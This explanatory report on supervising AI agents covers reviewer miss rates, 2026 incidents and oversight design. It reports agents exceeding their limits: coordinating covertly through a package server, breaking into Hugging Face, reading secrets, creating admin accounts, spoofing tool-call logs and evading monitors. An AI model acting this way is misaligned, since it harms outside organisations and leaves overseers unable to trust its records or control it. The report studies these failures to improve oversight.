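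Zanolini compared two ways to combine the verdicts of twelve small models. One rule approved a payment only if the models in favour had read at least two different sources, and the other counted votes. The two were equally safe, but the source rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best voting rule. The source rule withstood every attack only after Zanolini added an ordinary program, which persuasive text could not affect, to compare the fields of the records.

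These results concern payments, which usually have independent records. Coding agents may have fewer such records, but the principle still applies to the running example. A simple program would detect the connection to the server by comparing the operating-system record with a list of approved addresses, without analyzing the code, whereas a second model that reads the same transcript would miss it.

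### Who checks the reviewer

An automated reviewer's misses are among the actions it approved, and randomly sampling those actions is a very slow way to find them. In the example with 10 bad actions in 10,000, the classifier allows 9,952 actions, of which fewer than two are bad. At 30 seconds per action, a person would have to read for about 49 hours, on average, to come across one.

Planting known bad actions in a test environment is much more efficient, because the company knows what the reviewer should have caught. A measured miss rate of 17% is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction with 52 planted cases, and by about four with 300. The company would have to repeat the test whenever the reviewer's model or instructions are updated, since an update can change the miss rate without any visible sign.

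The number of flags in ordinary use is a poor substitute for such a test, because a model can receive fewer flags either by behaving better or by being harder to catch. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI presents this as evidence that Astra behaves better, which may well be right. But OpenAI also reports in the same document that Astra is less likely to write incriminating thoughts in its reasoning and could sometimes evade the internal monitors when researchers told it to.

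## How long did it take to notice agents that exceeded their limits in 2026?

A bad action that every reviewer misses may still be discovered later, and the harm it does depends partly on how long that takes. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had incidents in which agents exceeded their limits. Where the dates are known, the company running the agents took between nine days and three to four months to find out.

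### When each incident came to light

The table lists each event, its discovery and its disclosure separately. The Hugging Face row draws on OpenAI's August technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The row on Anthropic's tests draws on Anthropic's account and a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older people.

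| Incident | When it happened | When the operator noticed | Who noticed first | Record that revealed it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 19 July (first alert), 20 July (link to Hugging Face) | Hugging Face, by 13 July | Security data at Hugging Face; at OpenAI, an alert about unusual account activity, then matching credentials | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
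| OpenAI agents access a Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems during tests | From April | 24 July | Anthropic, unless an affected organisation did | Session transcripts | 30 July |
| Google's incident | May | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Confirmed in September |

The detection delay runs from the start of the event until someone recognised it, and the disclosure delay from then until the public heard. Where only the month is known, the delay is a range:

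| Incident | Detection delay | Disclosure delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, for Hugging Face | Under 3 days | About 3 days |
| Hugging Face breach, for OpenAI | 9 days | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | 44 to 74 days | Unconfirmed |
| Anthropic's tests, earliest event | 85 to 114 days | 6 days |
| Google's incident | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed, but 93 to 152 days for both delays together |

Where the times to detection and disclosure are both known, the companies went public within a week of finding out. OpenAI and Anthropic took far longer than that to notice that their agents had exceeded their limits.

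The delays in the table probably understate the problem, because the table can't include incidents that nobody has noticed. Some of these cases also came to light only because of others. According to Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic began its review after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, and without that disclosure the events of April might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### How two companies found one attack

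In July, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents instead exchanged messages through Artifactory, an internal server that supplied their software packages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety.

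According to the account quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents reached Hugging Face's internal systems, but the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected with such tests.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in, through a combination of signals in the security data it sorts with a language model. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July and publicly disclosed the break-in three days later. It could tell that an autonomous system had carried out thousands of actions, but not which model the system used or who was running it.

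OpenAI knew which agents it was running but not what they had done. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face realized that they were investigating the same event. While investigating a separate alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its own evidence included the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's server. The companies had to compare records to make the connection because each had only part of the explanation.

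### Warnings before the breach

Nine days is the delay for the attack on Hugging Face itself. People at OpenAI had seen related behaviour weeks earlier:

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident still didn't know about the message board |
| 27 June | An alert about a port sweep, a systematic search for open network connections | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
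| 5 July | An unauthorised administrator account on Artifactory, found after an outage | OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed credentials and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 8 to 13 July | No alert that led OpenAI to the attack | The agents regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests that day |

The agents posted their first message on 12 May, so a team at OpenAI saw this kind of activity within about two weeks. Someone looked at the record and recognised at least part of what was happening. But the warning also had to reach someone with the authority to stop the tests, and that person had to understand why it mattered.

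The decision of 27 June is the hardest to explain, because the responders had correctly identified the source. OpenAI gives no reasons for the advice to continue. A test of hacking ability produces traffic that looks like an attack, so staff may have taken the activity for a normal part of the test and been less alarmed by it, even though agents had found a way to use a shared server for something else.

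Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely accepts this. In its technical report, it writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it writes that they "should have".

### What OpenAI recorded and what it monitored

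OpenAI stored transcripts of the runs, including the models' reasoning, and Artifactory held the agents' messages. A security tool that watched for suspicious activity on the network and in accounts raised the alerts of 27 June and 19 July.

But the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests. The filters and automated reviewers that protect customers were also off. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that it had deliberately left the deployment safeguards off to measure what the models could do.

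That is a good reason to switch off safeguards that refuse requests or block actions, which would lower a model's score. It is a weaker reason to go without a monitor that only reads the transcript and alerts a person, because such a monitor could have left the score unchanged unless someone had to stop the run.

The agents' reasoning contained many signs that something was wrong, and a monitor would have needed little technical knowledge to recognize them. One agent wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token", and considered whether this was outside its task. Other agents described the activity as infrastructure hacking and declined to take part.

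The alert of 19 July concerned activity on OpenAI's own research systems, which the agents turned to after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. The security tool flagged unusual use of accounts connected with Artifactory. OpenAI stated in July that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, but according to the technical report, this discovery came six days after the attack had ended and was not initially linked to it.

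Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets (such as passwords and keys), took full control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. One agent solved its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began.

### Reading the record afterwards

Wijk and colleagues received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Reading them at one minute each would take one person about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks. Someone watching live would have seen nearly ten new items a minute, around the clock, for about five days.

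There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Even if each were one million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 31 years of full-time work to read them all.

Both investigations therefore relied on language models. Hugging Face used them to review a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. A person spending 30 seconds on each action would need about 142 hours. The company reports that the work took hours instead of the usual days.

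Safety filters hindered both investigations. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, which refused to analyze the log because it contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, on its own machines. Wijk and colleagues also had trouble with filters until OpenAI gave them access to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without filters. A company that plans to use a model to investigate its incidents should check beforehand that the model will read such material.

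Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and used about $400,000 in computing credits. OpenAI raised their usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. The models wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to understand, and the three researchers could check only some of it against the transcripts.

The models' mistakes were sometimes serious. One overlooked a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful code change under an innocent-sounding description, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often took the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the researchers could not rule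 out that it misled them on purpose.

Noticing the problem would have required far less reading than reconstructing it. The part of Artifactory that held the messages contained about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it on 20 July, and roughly 1.2 million of them belonged to the message board. The researchers estimate that over 90% of the rest related to cheating on security tasks and that less than 5% looked like ordinary use. By then, anyone who opened a few entries at random would almost certainly have found something strange. The proportion of strange entries must have been lower in the first days, but the message board grew quickly, with more than a thousand messages in its first few hours.

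### What the investigators could not establish

Wijk and colleagues believe their transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Most transcripts were missing some activity, often because the agent's isolated environment had restarted and wiped its recent history. The agents also communicated in places that the copied messages don't cover. Agents had gained administrator access on 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the messages, so some agents could have deleted or changed messages first. The researchers think this is unlikely but can't rule it out.

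The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, around the start of 12 July.

The two August reports seem to disagree about whether agents corrupted the record. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool calls affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found false tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one, the transcript shows a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST" because the agent had arranged for a hidden command to run instead.

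Both statements can be true if OpenAI means that no agent edited a stored log. The log would then accurately record what the harness received, even though that differed from what the machine did. All the cases the researchers found were obvious, small-scale tests, and the transcripts showed the agents setting up the deception, but more careful deception would be harder to find.

The reports also differ somewhat on why the agents attacked Hugging Face, even though the investigators had access to the models' reasoning. OpenAI stresses that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

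The largest gap in the evidence concerns the delay in noticing. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to examine the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. Their task did not include assessing the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its investigation, and the period ended before the alert of 19 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they mark it. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check key findings, but the public account of who missed which warning comes mainly from OpenAI.

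According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full independent investigation, including into how training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

### Searching old transcripts

Anthropic's incidents had left evidence in transcripts, but nobody recognised it for months. As at OpenAI, the tests ran without the monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse. Anthropic started its review on 23 July. That day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified all three incidents. On 27 July it notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the partner company involved in the tests.

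Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it took about a day to find incidents it had missed since April. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six in which the model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. At one minute per run, a person would need 2,350 hours to read them all, so software presumably did most of the searching.

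Spot checks would have had little chance of finding these runs. Anthropic would have had to read about 55,000 randomly chosen runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the six.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, closely reviewed a much smaller set of 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, or about 8%. At that rate, a supervisor who read about 30 random runs would have a 95% chance of finding at least one with an unsanctioned action.

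These figures don't mean that the agents AISI tested were thousands of times more likely to misbehave, because an unsanctioned action can be much less serious than breaking into another organisation's systems, and the tests and models may have differed too. But the contrast suggests that companies could have people read a small sample closely to learn what kinds of overreach occur, then use software to search every run for the serious ones.

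### What the companies changed

Hugging Face improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The attack had happened mostly over a weekend, which suggests that alerts previously took longer to reach a responder outside working hours.

OpenAI's main change was the wider monitoring described earlier, which has half-hour targets for alerts and decisions. OpenAI is also adding sensors on individual machines, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and automated checks of whether its alarms work. Responders will get a tool for stopping every test of a given type at once. OpenAI also wants software to end a test automatically if nobody answers a severe alert, but it was still building that system in August.

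To address the failures of May and June, OpenAI is also writing rules on which behaviour staff must report, including unauthorised coordination between agents. The rules will specify who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.

The new deadline could have made a large difference on 19 July. If the alert at 12:03 had counted as severe, responders would have had until 12:33 to show that it was false or pause the tests. That was more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. The deadline is less certain to have helped on 27 June, because staff who believed the activity was a normal part of the test might have dismissed the alert as false.

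The evidence that the new monitoring works is mostly retrospective. OpenAI reports that the system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That would have been at least nine days before the alert that started the investigation. In early experiments, OpenAI also found that its automated reviewer for Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

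These results are plausible because the agents described their plans openly. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, and a known attack is easier to catch than a new one. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for either result. The retrospective test also assumes that the people who received the alert would have acted on it, which they didn't do in June.

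More encouragingly, OpenAI stopped the training run involved in a later incident, on 20 September, whereas in June it had let the test continue. One case can't show that detection has become reliable, and comparing it with the five and a half hours in July would require the exact times of the agent's action, the alert and the stop.

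## What can a supervisor safely leave unwatched?

The companies in these incidents took days or months to notice what their agents had done. Such a delay matters little when an action can be reversed. A developer can usually undo a bad edit found three weeks later, but nobody can recall a customer list that an agent has sent to a stranger. Supervisors have time to follow only part of the work, so they should first watch the actions that can't be reversed.

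### Sorting actions before they run

To decide which actions to leave unwatched, a supervisor can ask whether someone could undo each action, how far its effects would reach, and how easily a person could check it afterwards.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, turn the first question into a scale with a default policy for each class:

| Class | Meaning | Default policy |
|---|---|---|
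| R0 | The action changes nothing | Act |
| R1 | The user can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further action repairs the effect at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4 | Nobody can recall or repair the effect | Never act without explicit approval |

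A change can be undone exactly only if someone saved the earlier state in full, the user already has the right to restore it, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

Waghmare and Sufi, of the company Two Much Labs, drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can use to reach files, databases and online services. They labelled 62% as changing nothing and 21% as irreversible. These labels are uncertain. Sufi later rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions, and only 75 of his ratings matched the draft. He rated 67 of the other 73 tools as harder to reverse than the draft had. People can easily overlook something that would prevent an undo, so a cautious supervisor should choose the stricter class when in doubt.

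A reversible action can still do harm. A company can withdraw a faulty release after ten minutes, but by then it may have charged thousands of customers twice, so it also matters how many people an action affects. The table below applies all three questions to ten ordinary actions. The last column contains judgements for a typical company, not research results.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Who could it affect? | How easy is a later check? | When should a person look? |
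|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a tracked file | Yes, from version control | The project | Easy, in the diff | Later, before merging |
| Search ordinary project files | Nothing to undo | Nobody, if no data can leave | Rarely necessary | No individual check |
| Run tests in a sandbox without network access | Yes, by discarding the sandbox | Nobody else | Easy | No individual check |
| Install a package the project already lists, in a sandbox | Yes, by discarding the sandbox | The project | Easy | No individual check |
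| Push to the agent's own branch in a private repository | Mostly | Colleagues | Easy | Later |
| Edit a script that runs automatically | The edit, but not what the script has already done | Anyone the script can reach | Easy, but perhaps too late | Before the script next runs |
| Delete an untracked file | Only from a backup | The developer | Hard, because the diff shows nothing | Before, unless a backup exists |
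| Send data to a new outside address | No | Anyone the data concerns | Hard | Before |
| Release a new version to customers | The code, but not its effects | Every customer | Varies | Before |
| Delete production data | Only back to the last backup | Every customer | Easy to notice, slow to repair | Before |

Anthropic makes some of the same distinctions in auto mode, whose classifier by default lets an agent install packages the project already lists and push to the session's working branch. A company has to classify actions rather than tools, because an agent can do all ten of these things through the shell.

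Two actions that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together, such as reading a confidential file and then opening a web page whose address contains part of it. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule for this case. Once an agent has read data, the rule requires a person's approval before any action that could carry data to an unapproved address. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs from two test suites and could link each of 29 successful attacks to a particular action. Their rule would have paused all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. In 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule.

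All 11 additional catches came from treating web requests as possible leaks. The replay shows only when the rule would have required human approval, which the person might have given anyway.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, so someone has to supervise while the agent works. This is a good argument for watching the activity in the last few rows of the table, but a weaker one for watching everything, since Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands when these arrived among many harmless ones. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that a person in the loop has no meaningful control if they receive the wrong evidence or arrive after the damage is done. A supervisor who answers fewer approval requests has more time to ask for the right evidence, such as a list of the records a command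 would delete.

### What limits and backups leave behind

Four common safeguards move actions towards the lighter end of the table, but each leaves something for the supervisor to handle.

When an agent works in a sandbox, a supervisor doesn't need to check most changes individually, because those changes can't affect anything outside it. The sandbox doesn't protect what people deliberately put inside it, or any service the agent can still contact. For example, OpenAI's agents used the server that supplied their software packages as a message board.

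**Narrow credentials** limit what an agent can do, even when it makes a bad decision. If its account can only read a test database, the agent can't use that account to delete the live one. But it may find another account. In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching settings and configuration files for other access tokens. Narrow credentials offer little protection if broader ones are stored on the same machine.

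Version control lets developers undo edits to tracked files, but an undo command can remove the wrong ones. Waghmare and Sufi tested a command that moves a branch back one commit. When a colleague had committed after the agent, the command removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this.

Backups protect data that version control doesn't cover, but restoring one can destroy later work. In eight tests where someone edited a file after the agent did, restoring the whole earlier file erased that person's edit every time. A method that compared the versions removed only the agent's change when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file for a person to sort out when they were on the same line.

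Slow detection makes this problem worse. Suppose an agent corrupts the database of a shop that takes 200 orders a day, and the shop discovers this after nine days, as long as OpenAI took to notice the Hugging Face attack. Restoring the last good copy would lose 1,800 orders unless someone could recover them separately. A backup is therefore a weaker reason to postpone checking a busy database than a file that rarely changes.

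None of these safeguards can get data back once it has left the company's systems. The company can make a leaked password useless by changing it, but it has no similar remedy for a customer's leaked medical history. Before an agent starts work, the company should therefore restrict the addresses the agent can contact.

Agent products themselves rarely offer rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls it the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and finds that reversing outside effects such as payments is rarer still. Part of the difficulty, according to *Revisable by Design* (2026), is that a program can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point but can reverse only some of what the agent has changed in the world.

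### How many sessions to read

Actions that don't need individual checks are still worth checking occasionally, because somebody may have put them in that category by mistake. How many sessions a supervisor needs to read depends on how rare the problem is.

If a share *p* of sessions contains a certain kind of event, a randomly chosen session has a 1 − p chance of not containing it. If the sessions are independent, the chance that none of *n* sessions contains it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself *n* times. This gives:

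chance of reading at least one event = 1 − (1 − p)^n

To have a 95% chance, the supervisor needs n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3 ÷ p for rare events. If a reader recognises only half of the events they read, *p* is effectively halved and the number of sessions doubles:

| Sessions with the event | Sessions to read for 95% | Time at three minutes each | Sessions if readers recognise half |
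|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 1.5 hours | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 hours | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 150 hours | 5,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,498 hours | 59,914 |

Three minutes allows only a quick look at a session. Sessions in *TraceDance* average 52 tool calls, so at 30 seconds per call, reading one in full takes about 26 minutes. That would raise the total from 150 hours to about 1,300. The assumption that a supervisor recognises half the events may also be optimistic for subtle problems, since participants in *Looks Fine to Me* inspected agents' work and still missed silent defects.

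The formula gives the chance of finding one example, which is much easier than finding them all. If 100 of 100,000 sessions contain a harmful action, a supervisor who reads 2,995 sessions at random will read about three of the harmful ones on average. That may be enough to reveal a problem and prompt a wider search, but it offers almost no protection against the other 97, so sampling can't replace a check before an irreversible action.

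*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* applies the same calculation to audits in which developers must explain work they approved in an interview. If 5% of contributions would fail such an audit, 45 audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, and 90 give a 99% chance.

For rare events, the paper recommends choosing cases partly by signs of risk. Suppose a program flags 5,000 of the 100,000 sessions, for instance because they touched production systems, and the flagged sessions include 80 of the 100 harmful ones. Since 1.6% of the flagged sessions are harmful, a supervisor needs to read only 186 of them for a 95% chance of reading at least one harmful one. At three minutes per session, that takes about nine hours.

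However, the other 20 harmful sessions are among the 95,000 unflagged sessions. The supervisor would have to read about 14,200 of these at random to have the same chance of reading a harmful one. Risk-based sampling finds familiar problems with little reading but doesn't reveal dangers the program isn't designed to detect. The paper therefore recommends choosing some audits at random or spreading them across the organisation, which also makes it possible to track changes over time.

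The formula also assumes that sessions are independent, but one badly configured agent may cause the same problem in hundreds of sessions on a single team. A sample drawn mostly from other teams could miss the problem entirely, and spreading the sample across teams reduces that risk.

### Designs that ask less often

Plan approval replaces many small decisions with one larger one. People seem to engage with it, since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans. But the agent may not follow an approved plan, and a supervisor who checks the list of changed files will see only departures inside the project.

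*SCOPE*, a proposed model for reviewing changes, also starts before any code exists. The team first discusses how much review a change needs, based on its risk and how much shared understanding it requires. A simple change may need only this discussion and an automated review, while a risky one also goes to the developer and independent colleagues. In an early evaluation, teams thought two or three of the four stages would be enough for many changes, but this doesn't show whether lighter review misses more defects.

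**Milestone check-ins** divide a run into stretches. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated where to put them to minimize people's total time. Every check takes time, but a late check means more steps to search and redo if something has gone wrong. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, only about 35% of ten-step runs contain no error.

The researchers tested their schedule with 48 people who supervised simulated agents. The agents filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game, and most runs contained a planted error. With check-ins, people finished in 229 seconds on average, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. Check-ins cut completion time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

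Most participants (81%) preferred the check-ins, and 83% agreed that they helped prevent harmful errors. But the study measured time and preference, not safety. The agents could repair every planted error by redoing some steps, so the results don't show whether check-ins would stop an agent from deleting a database. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

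**Smaller changes** may be easier to review afterwards. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this about the small tasks their interviewees delegated, but they didn't compare these with large ones. Splitting a job also doesn't reduce the total amount of code, and a single short command can still do irreversible damage.

**Learned check-ins** adapt to the developer. For *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 software engineers. Eleven preferred check-ins at milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The researchers then built Hedwig, a coding agent that uses a developer's approvals, refusals and corrections to learn when to check in.

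Hedwig scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, how much it could affect and how often the developer has refused similar actions. In the demonstration, actions that scored above 0.90 went ahead silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 also went ahead but were listed for later inspection, and those below 0.20 required a live check-in. Fixed rules, such as a ban on editing a certain folder, apply whatever the score.

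For their evaluation, Shukla and colleagues used invented histories for a cautious and a permissive developer. They compared Hedwig with Claude Code, which received each developer's preferences as written instructions. Another model judged which of 11 write operations needed a check-in:

| | Necessary check-ins made | Unnecessary check-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Hedwig, cautious developer | 4 of 4 | 2 |
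| Claude Code, cautious developer | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Hedwig, permissive developer | None needed | 4 |
| Claude Code, permissive developer | None needed | 0 |

The researchers ran each case once, without real developers, and describe the result as illustrative. It suggests that an agent may skip check-ins that written instructions require, which is a good reason to have a program enforce the important ones.

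A system that learns from approvals could also mistake inattention for trust. Claude Code users approve more than 90% of permission prompts, many of them probably by reflex, and in the evaluation Hedwig inferred that a developer wanted fewer check-ins if their history contained at least 90% approvals. Hedwig partly guards against this by also considering how carefully the developer reviews changes, but not yet whether a change is reversible. For now, a company could reasonably let such a system learn which tracked edits to mention, while fixed rules govern production data and outside connections.

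### Conditions for more autonomy

Wu and colleagues asked developers in an open question what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 answers they coded, 66% asked for more reliable work. But 59% also asked for at least one of three other properties:

- **Observable** (35%): the agent shows what it does and why. One developer wanted "a persistent, reviewable action log".
- **Bounded** (34%): the agent works within permissions and other limits.
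- **Reversible** (19%): people can undo mistakes or limit the damage.

In a separate question, 65% of respondents wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. These answers describe what would make developers comfortable, which isn't necessarily what would make the work safe. Still, the three properties address the risk that remains when an agent is usually reliable, because a rare mistake does less harm if people can see, contain and reverse it.

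The researchers found no association between how much autonomy respondents gave agents and their use of safeguards, so developers don't seem to add these protections on their own as they grant more freedom. Those who gave more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often. Autonomy depended far more on the developer than on the type of work, with differences between developers explaining about 28% of the variation and differences between activities such as testing and planning explaining only 2%. Wu and colleagues advise teams to agree on permissions.

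Before a team stops checking an action in advance, it can test whether the agent's limits hold, its actions are recorded and their effects can be undone. It can have the agent attempt a forbidden action in a test environment and confirm that the attempt fails. It can also perform a known action and look for it in a record the agent doesn't control, then practise restoring data after a colleague has made further changes. If the restoration wipes out the colleague's work, a person should still check the action beforehand.

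### When limits get in the way

People may switch off limits that slow them down. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Anthropic also describes a setting that disables all permission prompts for people tired of them, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with that setting on. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues more broadly that the burden of oversight can undermine the main reason for using an agent, which is that it works on its own.

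The objection is a good argument against limits that constantly interrupt harmless work, but a weaker one against limits that fit the work. In OpenAI's illustration of Auto-review, the sandbox let 9,280 of 10,000 actions run without review. A company can reduce maintenance for individual developers by supplying a sandbox that already includes the usual packages and approved addresses, so that the protected option is also the easiest to use.

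The company can also put the most important limits where a developer in a hurry can't remove them. If the agent's account can't delete production data, turning off every approval prompt on a laptop won't let it. This protection fails if the developer lends the agent a personal account with full access, so the company also has to keep such accounts off the machines where agents run and give developers a quick way to request extra access when a task needs it.
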